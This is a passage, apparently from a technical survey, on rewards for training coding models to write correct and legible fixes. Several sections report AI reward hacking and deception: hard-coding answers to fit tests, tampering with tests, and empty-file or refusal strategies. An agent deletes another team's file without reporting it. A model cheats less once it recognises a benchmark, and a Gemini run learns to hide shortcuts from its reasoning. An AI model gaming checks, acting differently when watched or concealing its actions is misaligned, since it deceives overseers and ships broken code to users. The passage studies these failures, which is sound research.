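To prevent this, REAL combines the quality reward with the share of tests that the program passes:

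reward = *α* × quality + (1 − *α*) × share of tests passed

With *α* at one half, which makes the reward a plain average, the example becomes:

- genuine attempt: 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55
- empty file: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.50

A genuine attempt now scores slightly higher on average than the empty file. If the model's programs passed 60% of their tests, a genuine attempt would average 0.40 and the empty file would score higher again. With equal weights, writing code scores higher on average only when the share of clean attempts and the share of tests passed add up to more than 1.

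Individual answers can also get odd scores:

| Answer | Quality | Tests passed | Quality-only reward | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty file | 1 | 0% | 1 | 0.50 |
| Correct, with one missing annotation | 0 | 100% | 0 | 0.50 |
| Clean, with a bug | 1 | 75% | 1 | 0.875 |
| Clean and correct | 1 | 100% | 1 | 1 |

The clean program with a bug scores higher than the correct program with a missing annotation, although most users would want the correct one. REAL also gives a reward of −1 to programs that fail to run. An empty file would get this penalty if a test called a missing function, but not if the file ran and printed nothing.

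A safer rule is to count quality only once the code works, so the empty file would earn nothing. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 50 papers, recommends using tests as the main reward wherever they are available and making rewards for secondary goals depend on passing them.

*PurpCode* (2025), another project on training models to write secure code, ran into the same problem, because its models learned that writing no code is always "secure". It therefore gives the full reward only for an answer that contains code and is secure. A refusal without code gets 0.8, because models should refuse malicious requests and because refusing is better than writing vulnerable code. But if vulnerable code gets no reward, refusing still gets a higher average reward than writing code for any model whose code is secure less than 80% of the time.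 Whether a model learns to refuse too often would then depend on the rest of its training.

### How much did adding tests help?

Yao and colleagues also trained models with each half of the reward separately. These are the results for the smallest and largest models on 519 programming problems, with MyPy as the quality check:

| Model size | Reward used in training | Passed all tests | Clean MyPy report | Both |
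|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | None | 19.7% | 21.8% | 5.0% |
| | Tests only | 25.0% | 17.3% | 7.5% |
| | Quality only | 4.4% | 99.8% | 4.4% |
| | Both | 30.6% | 95.6% | 29.1% |
| 7 billion parameters | None | 59.0% | 15.8% | 10.8% |
| | Tests only | 66.7% | 15.0% | 12.1% |
| | Quality only | 56.5% | 94.4% | 54.1% |
| | Both | 66.7% | 92.3% | 62.0% |

With the quality-only reward, the small model got almost perfect reports but solved only 23 problems, down from 102. The larger model solved almost as many problems as before, and the share of its programs that were both correct and clean rose fivefold. So a reward for clean reports doesn't always lead to empty programs. This may be because a stronger model can write clean, working code often enough to earn the reward that way.

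On a set of database tasks, rewarding only tests reduced the larger model's share of programs with no detected security problem from 88.2% to 5.9%. The combined reward raised it to 100%.

These results are good evidence that the combined reward does what it was designed to do, but weaker evidence that the code got better. The researchers measured quality with the same detectors they had used in training, and they didn't ask people to read the programs. On one set of security tasks, for example, the larger model scored 82.9% for quality when trained with REAL and 47.0% when trained with security tests as the quality reward, but only REAL had been trained on that measure. REAL's programs also passed the functional tests more often (75.6% versus 63.4%), which is harder to attribute to the choice of detectors.

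Kadam compared several techniques with best-of-n sampling, which keeps the draft with the fewest warnings. The techniques that involved further training clearly beat this baseline only on issue counts from their own analysers. In a wider comparison of 66 techniques on one model, 51 improved their main target over a single draft, but only one clearly beat best-of-n on that target, about as many as chance would produce. Techniques meant to improve security reduced the number of detected problems far more often than they raised the share of programs that were both secure and working.

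### Scores that count warnings

An analyser can also give partial credit. Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, took Pylint's overall score, which runs from 0 to 10, and divided it by 10. By default, Pylint calculates the score like this, with zero as the minimum:

score = 10 − 10 × (5 × errors + other warnings) / statements

Because the formula divides by the number of statements, adding code can raise the score without fixing any warnings. A program with ten statements and two style warnings scores 8. If the model adds ten statements that trigger no warnings, such as assignments to unnecessary variables, the score rises to 9, even though both original warnings remain and there is more code to read.

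A penalty for each warning has the opposite effect, because every extra line could trigger another warning. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) lowers the reward for code that passes its tests but triggers serious security findings. If such a penalty is large, a model could earn a higher reward by leaving out error handling or a feature that tends to trigger warnings.

Ouyang and colleagues compared the Pylint reward with four others: whether the answer contained code, whether Python could parse it, how closely it resembled a reference solution, and what share of tests it passed. They trained four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 1,438 hard problems. These are the shares of problems each model solved on HumanEval, a standard set of short programming tasks:

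| Model | Before training | Pylint reward | Test reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 88.4% | 85.4% | 91.5% |
| Seed-Coder | 84.8% | 85.4% | 84.8% |
| DiffuCoder | 65.2% | 67.7% | 59.1% |
| Dream-Coder | 70.1% | 73.8% | 68.3% |

Ouyang and colleagues conclude that the Pylint reward is a strong alternative to running tests, and it cut training time by up to half for some models. The accuracy results are less convincing. Seed-Coder's gain on HumanEval amounts to one problem out of 164, and the researchers trained every model with the same random seed. On other benchmarks, the test reward sometimes did better.

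Still, none of the four models collapsed into writing nothing, even though the Pylint reward included no tests. This may be because they were much larger than the model that did worst with REAL's quality-only reward, and because their training lasted at most 719 steps.

A narrower reward did more damage. When Ouyang and colleagues rewarded DiffuCoder only for code that Python could parse, its HumanEval score fell from 65.2% to 49.4%. Adding a second reward didn't necessarily help. DiffuCoder scored 47.6% when the researchers summed the rewards for containing code and for passing tests, but up to 64.6% when they introduced the rewards one at a time and moved on only once the model was doing well.

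The researchers measured only whether programs passed their tests, and they acknowledge that the rewards might rank differently on readability or maintainability.

### Passing both checks without solving the task

Adding tests to the reward rules out the empty file but not code written to fit the tests. Suppose the invoice function has two tests. One supplies an empty list and expects 0, and the other supplies three invoices, one of them overdue, and expects 1. This program passes both:

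```python
def count_overdue(invoices: list[Invoice], today: date) -> int:
    """Return the number of unpaid invoices past their due date."""
    if len(invoices) == 3:
        return 1
    return 0
```

MyPy reports no problems, so the program earns the full combined reward. It also has clear names, little nesting and a comment that looks helpful but is false. Pylint would warn that the function never uses `today`, but the model could clear that warning by mentioning `today` in a condition that has no effect.

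To write such code, a model has to know or guess what the tests contain. This is easy if the task description includes examples or if an agent can open the test files. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) lists several known ways to game code rewards, including hard-coding answers, modifying tests and redefining operators so that a comparison returns true. Hidden, more varied tests make hard-coding difficult, but they don't measure whether the code is readable.

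Another remedy is to train a detector to recognise cheating and subtract its score from the reward. *hacktrace* (2026) tried several versions of

reward = *R* − *λψ*

where *R* is the original reward, *ψ* is how suspicious the code looks on a scale from 0 to 1, and *λ* sets the size of the penalty. The trouble is that honest code can look suspicious too. Two of the detectors gave honest programs that passed their tests average scores of 0.34 and 0.14. With *λ* at 10, a common setting in the study, those programs would lose an average of 3.4 and 1.4 points for doing nothing wrong.

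With a penalty based on the model's self-reports, only 6.2% of attempts late in training were honest and passed. Penalising only scores above 0.5 raised this to 17.1%, but also left more cheating, at 5.2% of attempts. A penalty for illegible code would involve the same trade-off, since a correct fix often has to add complexity.

### How often do current agents cheat?

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker that measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test, which has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, or reaching a goal in a way that undermines it. One agent had to free up space in file storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another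 team was still using and finished the task without reporting the deletion.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The best models now rarely cheat on these tests, so reinforcement learning doesn't have to lead to frequent cheating. But the rates cover many kinds of task and don't show how often agents suppress a warning or write code to fit a test.

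A low rate of cheating can also depend on whether the model recognises a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious way to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. This was a quick experiment on a single environment, and peralice calls the findings very tentative, but the results are still a reason to check agents' ordinary work as well as their benchmark scores.

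### Penalising the visible sign of a shortcut

A penalty can also teach a model to stop showing that it cheated. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty meant for taking shortcuts accidentally also applied to the reasoning the model wrote before answering. The model could therefore lose reward for mentioning a shortcut.

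*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a small training run that was not part of any production model. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

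These percentages are shares of the shortcuts, not of all tasks. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. The number taken silently would have risen from about 11 to 46, while those discussed openly fell only from about 89 to 80. Anyone who judged the run by the model's vocabulary would have thought shortcuts had become much rarer.

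In a comparable run where the reward no longer depended on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. The penalty therefore probably caused the silence, although one pair of runs can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere. Google cites the incident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning.

The incident concerned reasoning text, not code, and nobody measured whether the code became harder to understand. It does support a general worry about rewarding models for clean analyser reports, because a model can also remove a warning and keep the problem, as with the temperature declared as `Any`. But clearing a warning often fixes the code, whereas leaving out the sentence that mentions a shortcut doesn't fix the shortcut. We therefore can't use Google's figures to estimate what share of cleared warnings would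 be cosmetic.

### Do rewards make code longer?

If a language model or a person, rather than an analyser, decides the reward, the model being trained may learn to write more. Kadam cites a study of reinforcement learning from human feedback by Singhal and colleagues, which found that much of the improvement in reward came from longer answers. The models that predicted human ratings had learned to score longer answers higher, so the models trained on those predictions learned to write longer answers.

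The training procedure can add its own bias. Kadam also cites Liu and colleagues, who found that GRPO, a widely used method that compares several answers to the same task, artificially lengthens answers, especially wrong ones. In its original form, GRPO spreads the penalty for a wrong answer over all its tokens. A penalty of 1 comes to 0.01 per token for a 100-token answer but only 0.0025 for a 400-token answer, so training discourages long mistakes less strongly than short ones.

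Either bias could plausibly lead a coding model to add comments, checks and helper functions that nobody needs. But Kadam notes that neither group studied code quality directly, and knows of no direct measurement of whether longer reasoning leads to longer code.

Ouyang and colleagues found that two of their models wrote shorter answers when the reward was similarity to a concise reference solution. But the researchers had told those models to think before answering, so the shorter answers may contain less reasoning and just as much code.

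## Can training reward a legible fix directly?

A reward based on tests or warnings gives a model little reason to keep a fix easy to follow. Researchers have tried to encourage legible fixes by penalising large edits, training models to convince a weaker reader, and having another model score readability. These are all better measures of legibility than a warning count, but each can still favour a fix that would be hard to maintain.

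### Taking off points for large edits

After measuring over-editing on planted bugs, Zhu and colleagues trained a model to avoid it. A repair that fails its tests earns −0.2. A repair that passes earns

reward = 0.1 − excess edit distance

where the excess is the size of the edit beyond the smallest known fix, as a share of the function's tokens. Here are the rewards for repairing the invoice function when it wrongly counts invoices due today:

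| Repair | Excess edit distance | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Change `<=` to `<` | 0 | 0.10 |
| Change it and add a needless check for an empty list | 0.186 | −0.09 |
| Replace the whole body with one `return sum(...)` line | 0.56 | −0.46 |
| Any repair that fails a test | – | −0.20 |

The one-line version needs 15 token changes in a 25-token body, a distance of 0.60. The smallest fix accounts for 0.04 of that, which leaves an excess of 0.56. The one-line version works, and many Python programmers would like it, but it scores lower than a repair that leaves the bug in place. So does any correct repair with an excess above 0.3, because 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2, which is the score for a failed repair. GPT-5.4's passing repairs had an average excess of 0.395, so a typical one would have scored below a failure.

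The training method compares each attempt with the average of 16 attempts at the same bug. If 15 attempts fail and one succeeds with the `sum` line, the average reward is −0.216. The failures score slightly above that average and the only correct repair scores well below it, so training would push the model away from the one attempt that worked. This should matter less as the model improves and produces some small correct repairs for most bugs.

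The penalty also depends on the function's length. It is 0.186 for adding the empty-list check to a 25-token body, but would be only about 0.023 for adding the same two lines to a 250-token body, although a reviewer has just as much new code to read.

### What the model learned

Zhu and colleagues used 4,141 broken programs to train Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in four ways. They then tested it on the 14 kinds of bug from training and on 20 new kinds, such as swapping `any` for `all` or `break` for `continue`. They also checked its general ability on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, where it had scored 32.6% before training.

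| Training method | Passed, familiar bugs | Passed, new kinds of bug | Excess, new kinds of bug | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate the smallest known fixes | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | 17.7% |
| Imitate its own smallest passing repairs | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.107 | 25.7% |
| Prefer its smallest passing repair to its largest | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 | 28.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with the reward above | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | 33.2% |

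Training the model to imitate known fixes taught it to undo particular changes, but it lost much of its ability to do anything else. Reinforcement learning was the only method that made edits much smaller without weakening the model elsewhere. It used 16 attempts per bug, while the two methods that trained on the model's own repairs used eight. Zhu and colleagues got a similar result when they reduced reinforcement learning to eight attempts.

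They also varied the reward:

| Reward | Passed | Excess edit distance | Added cognitive complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 73.5% | 0.189 | 0.68 |
| Edit size only | 77.5% | 0.070 | 0.28 |
| Edit size and cognitive complexity | 77.0% | 0.151 | 0.77 |
| Tests and edit size | 78.2% | 0.050 | 0.19 |

When the researchers added cognitive complexity to the reward, the model's repairs became about four times as complex as when the reward used only tests and edit size. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the score is too coarse for small repairs. Most one-token fixes don't change it, so it rarely distinguishes between two good repairs. That could explain why the extra term didn't help, but not why complexity went up. The experiment used one small model, so it doesn't show that complexity rewards always make repairs more complex.

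The model did well even when the reward covered only edit size. Zhu and colleagues attribute this largely to how they made the bugs. If someone breaks a working function by changing one token, the smallest repair is nearly always the right one. Real bugs can require larger fixes, such as adding code for a whole case the programmer left out.

The researchers therefore tried the trained models on Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs, using only bugs that developers had fixed within a single method. Training on Python made the Java edits smaller too, at least for the few bugs that these models could fix. The 4-billion-parameter model's average edit fell from 51.9 tokens to 35.3, and its excess from 0.114 to 0.060. A 14-billion-parameter model's edits shrank less, from 40.3 tokens to 34.5. After training, the smaller model repaired only 7.0% of the bugs and the larger one 14.5%, both slightly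 fewer than before.

### A penalty that never outweighs correctness

Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *QiMeng-PRepair*, also penalise large edits, but under their reward a correct repair always beats a wrong one. They first have a model break working programs to create its own training bugs. It writes 32 broken versions of each program, and they keep four that differ as much as possible from one another. The model then makes several attempts to repair each one. A failing repair earns 0 and a passing one earns

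reward = 1 − *β* / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Here *z* is how many standard deviations larger the edit is than the average passing repair in the group, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty applies only if enough of the group passes. Otherwise every passing repair earns 1, so the model learns to fix the bug before it learns to keep the edit small. In the main Python experiment, *β* was 0.05 and the required pass rate was 80%.

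Suppose a model makes five attempts at the invoice bug. Three change one line, one replaces the body with the `sum` line, and one fails. Four of the five pass, so the penalty applies. The one-line repairs each receive a reward of 0.98, the rewrite receives 0.96, and the failure receives 0. If one more attempt had failed, the penalty would not have applied and each correct repair would have received 1.

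The formula doesn't need a known smallest fix, which makes it easier to use on real bugs. But it scores each repair only against the model's other attempts, so if every attempt is a sprawling rewrite, the least sprawling one still gets the best score.

Ke and colleagues measured how often a model passed the tests with an edit no larger than the known fix. For a 7-billion-parameter model repairing Python, the rate was 60.7% before training. Training on tests alone lowered it to 47.4%, while training with the edit penalty raised it to 81.6%. The differences were larger in Verilog, a language for designing circuits, where the rate was 36.7% before training, 8.5% after training on tests alone and 68.1% with the penalty.

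One example is a function that should round a number to the nearest integer, with halves rounded away from zero. The broken version rounds halves the wrong way. The model trained with the penalty swapped "round up" and "round down" on two lines. The model trained only on tests rewrote the function, and its version rounds −14.5 to −14 instead of −15.

### Paying for the lines a fix needs

Zhan and colleagues argue that edit size is the wrong thing to reward. In two models' attempts at the same bugs, smaller edits correlated only weakly with passing the tests (0.13 and 0.14). Edit size is therefore a weak predictor of correctness, and they conclude that a model trained to make smaller edits will fix fewer bugs.

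Their method, PreciseCoder, instead rewards the model for editing the right lines. It uses the precision score from the *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, the share of edited lines that the fixes needed, along with *recall*, the share of the program's bugs that the model fixed. The two scores combine into

*F*₁ = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

and the full reward is

reward = ⅔ × (1 if all tests pass, otherwise 0) + ⅓ × *F*₁

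For a program with two one-line bugs, this gives:

| Repair | Precision | Recall | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes both bugs and edits two lines | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Fixes both bugs but edits ten lines | 20% | 100% | 0.78 |
| Fixes one bug and edits one line | 100% | 50% | 0.22 |
| Fixes neither bug | 0% | 0% | 0 |

A repair that passes always earns at least 0.67, and one that fails earns at most 0.33. The model also gets some credit for fixing one bug of two, which neither of the edit-size rewards gives. (In the actual training, PreciseCoder puts the two parts of the reward on a common scale within each group of attempts before adding them.)

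Precision and recall both matter in the formula. When Zhan and colleagues replaced *F*₁ with precision alone, their 4-billion-parameter model became more precise but passed 52.3% of the tasks instead of 55.3%, because editing less is the safest way to avoid unnecessary edits. With recall alone, it passed 57.2% but made less precise edits, because unnecessary lines no longer lowered the reward.

PreciseCoder made edits much smaller. The 4-billion-parameter model edited 13.8 lines per task after training on tests alone and 3.0 with PreciseCoder, and its pass rate was almost the same. The models also became better at leaving working code alone, although the training data contained no correct programs. When asked to debug programs with no known bugs, a 27-billion-parameter model left 31.1% of them unchanged before training, 26.9% after training on tests alone and 45.8% with PreciseCoder.

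PreciseCoder also helped with real issues on SWE-bench Verified, although its training used only single-line bugs in single files. A 9-billion-parameter model trained with PreciseCoder resolved 32.7% of the issues, compared with 28.1% when trained on tests alone. Its successful patches changed 29% more lines than the developers' patches, compared with 58% more for the model trained on tests alone.

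Some of the benefit transferred to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that Zhan and colleagues couldn't train. When they gave it the reasoning that their 9-billion-parameter model had written about each bug, its precision rose from 61.5% to 66.1% and its pass rate rose by about a point. Evidently, some of what the small model learned could be written down, such as which line was wrong and whether another edit was worth making.

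### Does a penalty on edit size cost correctness?

Ke and colleagues say that encouraging smaller edits doesn't harm correctness and can help the model locate bugs. Zhan and colleagues say that it costs correctness. They tested Ke and colleagues' reward on their own models, so we can compare the results directly. These are the shares of tasks that each model passed:

| Study | Model and language | Tests only | Ke and colleagues' penalty | PreciseCoder |
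|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ke and colleagues | 3 billion parameters, Python | 80.5% | 79.1% | – |
| | 7 billion, Python | 89.8% | 91.2% | – |
| | 3 billion, Verilog | 47.9% | 52.6% | – |
| | 7 billion, Verilog | 68.4% | 68.7% | – |
| Zhan and colleagues | 4 billion, Python | 55.1% | 53.3% | 55.3% |
| | 9 billion, Python | 63.9% | 59.3% | 62.5% |
| | 27 billion, Python | 76.3% | 77.3% | 79.3% |

The penalty lowered the pass rate in three comparisons and raised it in four. Several of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. The largest loss, 4.6 points for the 9-billion-parameter model, is less likely to be, but PreciseCoder also did slightly worse than tests alone on that model. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, adding edit size to the reward raised the pass rate by 4.7 points.

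The weak correlation also doesn't show that a model must give up correctness to make smaller edits. It means that a small edit is only slightly more likely to pass than a large one, which is a good reason not to use edit size as a substitute for tests.

Much may depend on how strong the penalty is. When Ke and colleagues raised *β* from 0.05 to 0.25, their 7-billion-parameter model's pass rate on Python fell from 91.2% to 88.8%. They say the best settings differ between datasets, so the penalty may have been poorly tuned for some of Zhan and colleagues' models. On this evidence, a penalty on edit size is fairly safe only if it is mild. PreciseCoder gave the best overall results in Zhan and colleagues' tests, but it needs programs with known fixes for every bug.

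Both groups found that training on tests alone raised pass rates and usually made over-editing worse, so some of the over-editing in today's models may come from how developers train them.

### What a small edit can hide

Suppose the invoice function starts counting at 1 instead of 0. Here is a one-token repair:

```diff
-    total = 1
+    total = False
```

Python treats `False` as zero in arithmetic, so the count comes out right and the tests pass. The edit is the same size as the obvious fix, and all three rewards would score the two equally. But a reader would wonder why a count starts as `False`, and if nothing is overdue, a report that prints the result will read "False invoices overdue".

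A size penalty can also make code harder to understand, because the smallest way to add a rule to deeply nested code is usually to nest another condition. Penalizing every changed line would give an agent less reason to write new tests, even though Goel and colleagues found that the tests agents add catch many bugs.

Zhan and colleagues warn that a wrong fix could be harder to spot in review when the edit is minimal and precise. A sixty-line rewrite, by contrast, gives the reviewer a reason to be suspicious. The annotators in Zhu and colleagues' earlier comparison found smaller patches easier to review, but all of those patches passed their tests. It is hard to find any experiment on whether people catch more mistakes in fixes from models trained to make small edits.

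### Training against a weaker reader

A more direct approach is to reward a model when a weaker reader can tell whether its answer is right. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) did this with grade-school math problems, using models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family.

They first showed why rewarding legibility might be needed. A model rewarded only for correct answers became much more accurate, but it began to solve each problem in several different ways, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. Human contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct, and they were slower and less accurate with the solutions the model wrote after this training than with those it wrote before.

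The alternative is a game between a large model, the *prover*, and a much smaller one, the *verifier*:

1. The researchers train the verifier to tell correct solutions from wrong ones.
2. They train the prover in two roles, which the prompt assigns at random. In the *helpful* role, it earns reward for solutions that are correct and convince the verifier. In the *sneaky* role, it earns reward for solutions that are wrong and convince the verifier.
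3. They add the prover's new solutions to the verifier's training data, including the wrong ones that fooled it.
4. They start again from the original models with the new data.

Without the sneaky role, the verifier would mostly see honest mistakes, and the prover could learn to persuade it with bad arguments. In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, the reward came from two simple tests that didn't change during training, and the model learned to pass them with wrong programs. Here, the verifier improves each time the prover finds a way around it.

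For each problem, the reward depends on how far the verifier's score for a solution is above the average. If a solution scores 0.8 above it, the rewards are:

| Solution | Helpful role | Sneaky role |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and convincing | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| Wrong and convincing | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| No more convincing than average, right or wrong | −1 | −1 |

An unconvincing correct solution therefore gets a lower reward than this convincing wrong one. Similarly, Zhu and colleagues' method can score a large correct edit below a failure. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, but training went worse. They suspect that the two roles soon developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without looking for the error.

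Over the rounds, contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. They became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, whose flaws grew subtler, although Kirchner and colleagues warn that this part of the study may have been flawed. Solutions that convinced a small model for good reasons were easier for people to check, and those that fooled it were more likely to fool people. This is evidence that a small model can stand in for human readers during training.

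The game preserved legibility but didn't improve it. By the end of training, the helpful prover solved many more problems, and people could check its solutions about as well as those from before training. But it was less accurate than a model trained only to be correct, a gap Kirchner and colleagues call a *legibility tax*. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports accuracy of about 60% for the helpful prover, compared with 80% for the other model.

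The verifier's size also mattered. The game worked when the verifier had roughly a thousandth of the prover's computing power. Training became unstable when it had a ten-thousandth, and when the two had equal power, the prover solved problems well but its solutions were hard for people to follow. A project using this method would probably have to find a suitable verifier by trial and error.

### Solving first and explaining afterwards

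Kim and Lee try to avoid the loss in accuracy by splitting the work between two models. They train the solver only to get the right answer. The translator rewrites the solver's solution so that a small verifier can check it, and must keep the final answer. A sneaky version of the translator argues for wrong answers, as in the original game.

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. On 1,024 test problems, the solver got 57.0% right and the translator got 56.9%, while a model that Kim and Lee trained with a version of the ordinary game got only 22.3%. That gap probably exaggerates the benefit because, as Kim and Lee acknowledge, the ordinary game's model had to write a checkable solution without reasoning privately first. Translation generally made the solutions shorter and better structured, but nobody tested whether people could check them more easily.

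Both studies used mathematics, and published tests of the method on code fixes are hard to find. The method would suit code fixes in some ways. The helpful prover would write correct fixes, the sneaky prover would write plausible patches with subtle bugs, and the verifier would try to tell them apart by reading the diff. A team could then check whether human reviewers also got better at telling them apart.

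The translator's job is harder with code than with arithmetic, where it is easy to check that two solutions reach the same number. Two versions of a function can give the same result on every test and still behave differently on an untested input, such as an empty list or a missing date, so a translator that tidies a fix could introduce a new bug. It might also turn a one-line diff into a twenty-line one.

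Even a perfect verifier would reward only the part of legibility that makes a fix easy to check. A fix that writes out every case separately can be easy to check but tedious to change, and the verifier would accept it as readily as one that a programmer could easily extend.

### Learning which code people prefer

A *reward model* learns to score answers from examples of which answer is better. Developers usually train one on pairs. If it gives two pieces of code the scores *a* and *b*, the predicted probability that the first is better is

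*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *a*))

A one-point lead gives a 73% probability. Training adjusts the scores so that the predictions match the examples as closely as possible. Another model can then train on the scores. Kirchner and colleagues trained their verifier in much the same way, using pairs of one correct and one wrong solution.

In *Themis*, Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) tested dozens of existing reward models and found them of limited use for judging anything except the correctness of code. They collected more than 350,000 pairs covering correctness, speed, memory use, security, and readability together with maintainability, and used them to train reward models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. A user can ask these models to judge code on any combination of the five qualities.

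Some of the pairs come from changes that developers made to single files in GitHub projects. These pairs are well suited to judging fixes because the model sees two versions of the same code, whereas De Silva and colleagues' pairs contained unrelated snippets. But a developer's change is only indirect evidence of which version is easier to read, since programmers sometimes make code worse while trying to improve it. A reward model can also score code that won't run on its own, such as one file from a large project, where tests may be impractical.

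A reward model that usually picks the better of two existing versions may still be a poor target for training. The model being trained can produce code unlike any of the examples, and training reinforces whatever raises the score. If the clearer version in most pairs has more comments, the trained model may learn to add comments whether or not they help. Comparing the reward model with people's choices before training may not reveal this problem, because people's code contains few attempts to exploit the scoring.

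Developers can also list the qualities they want to reward. *Decomposer* (2026), a project that turns written music into short programs, rewards readability using 12 yes-or-no questions answered by a language model. Five cover general readability, such as variable reuse, comments and formatting, and the other seven cover concise use of the music language. A program that satisfies nine of the 12 gets a readability score of 0.75.

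A checklist makes the reward more stable and lets people see what it covers. It also shows the model exactly what to imitate. If one question concerned comments, this line could earn the point:

```python
total += 1  # add one to total
```

The comment only repeats the code. A reward model might penalise it, if its training examples happened to include enough useless comments.

Researchers need to measure legibility with something other than the reward to find out whether either kind of reward improves it. Kadam found few studies of reward models for any aspect of code quality besides correctness, and no study of code that rewarded a judge's readability score and controlled for the judge's tendency to favour longer answers. In one well-known project, CodeUltraFeedback, the language model that measured the improvement had also labelled the training data.

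Kadam's own experiment shows why a separate measure matters, although its reward was based on tests and warnings, not a readability model. With best-of-four sampling, Gemma 4 31B's code had 19.2 issues per 1,000 lines before reinforcement learning and 12.9 after. The judge, which was not used in training, scored the code almost the same, at 4.48 out of 5 before and 4.51 after.

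## How can a fix be checked before it is accepted?

However developers train a coding agent, someone still has to decide whether to accept each fix it proposes. Suppose the invoice function stops with an error if an invoice has no due date, and a linter flags the two nested `if`s below that check. An agent proposes this change:

```diff
 def count_overdue(invoices, today):
     total = 0
     for invoice in invoices:
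-        if invoice.due is None:
-            raise ValueError("no due date")
-        if not invoice.paid:
-            if invoice.due < today:
-                total += 1
+        if not invoice.paid and invoice.due and invoice.due < today:
+            total += 1
     return total
```

The agent describes this as "Merge nested conditions". The new code is shorter and easy to read, but it silently skips invoices with no due date. If somebody forgets to enter a date, the shop may never chase the payment.

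### Running the tests

The three-invoice test used earlier still passes, because all three invoices have dates. Only a test with a missing date would catch the problem.

*CodeCureAgent* indicates how much tests add to other automatic checks. Its agent handled 1,000 warnings from the analyser SonarQube in 106 Java projects. Each change had to compile, remove the warning without adding new ones, and pass the project's tests. The researchers then switched off some checks and counted the fixes that passed the remaining ones but would have failed the full set.

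| Checks in use | Bad fixes accepted, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Compiling and analyser | 9 |
| Compiling only | 123 |
| None | 249 |

The tests caught only nine bad fixes that the other two checks missed. More than nine fixes may have broken something, since the count includes only faults that the existing tests could detect.

An agent that sees test failures can also adjust its fix until they go away. One warning in the study concerned "zip bombs", small archives that expand to an enormous size and crash the program that opens them. The agent added a limit on how far an archive could expand, two tests failed, and it raised the limit until they passed. The first limit may well have been too strict, but the tests show only that the new limit accepts the project's own files, not that it would stop an attack. In another case, the agent rightly edited a test that assumed one style of line ending.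 A reviewer should still look at any change to the tests separately, because it changes the standard for accepting the fix.

Tests can also reject good fixes. OpenAI warns that tests from past pull requests can be too strict because developers wrote them to check one particular change rather than every valid solution.

### Rerunning the analyser

The linter no longer reports nested `if`s in the invoice function, so the proposed fix passes this check too. No linter rule requires a function to report missing dates.

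Blyth, Licorish and colleagues (2025), in *Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop*, combined analysers with tests. They had GPT-4o write Python programs for 470 tasks and revise each one for up to ten rounds, using warnings from Pylint and from Bandit, a security analyser. A program that passed its tests always ranked above one that failed. Otherwise, the loop kept a revision if its weighted count of warnings was no higher than before. These are the results when the model saw up to five warnings per round:

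| Share of programs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| With a security warning | 44.6% | 14.9% |
| With a naming, layout or documentation warning | 85.8% | 11.4% |
| With a reliability warning | 57.1% | 13.1% |
| With a maintainability warning | 13.1% | 1.3% |
| Passing the tests | 37.2% | 47.5% |

The test gate seems to have worked, since more programs passed at the end. Some of that gain probably came from showing the model the errors from failed tests. The other figures are less informative because the same analysers guided and scored the revisions.

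The weights also allow a revision to replace a minor problem with a worse one. A security warning deducts between 10 and 30 points, and any other warning deducts 3, so a missing description at the top of a file counts as much as a catch-all exception handler. The loop accepts ties, so it would keep a revision that added the missing description but introduced a catch-all handler. The researchers counted 131 cases in which a revision introduced such a handler, although later rounds may have removed some of them.

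One example in the study shows why an analyser can't replace tests. A function counted the rows in a database table by inserting the table's name into a query, and Bandit warned that an attacker could insert a command instead. In simplified form, GPT-4o made this change:

```diff
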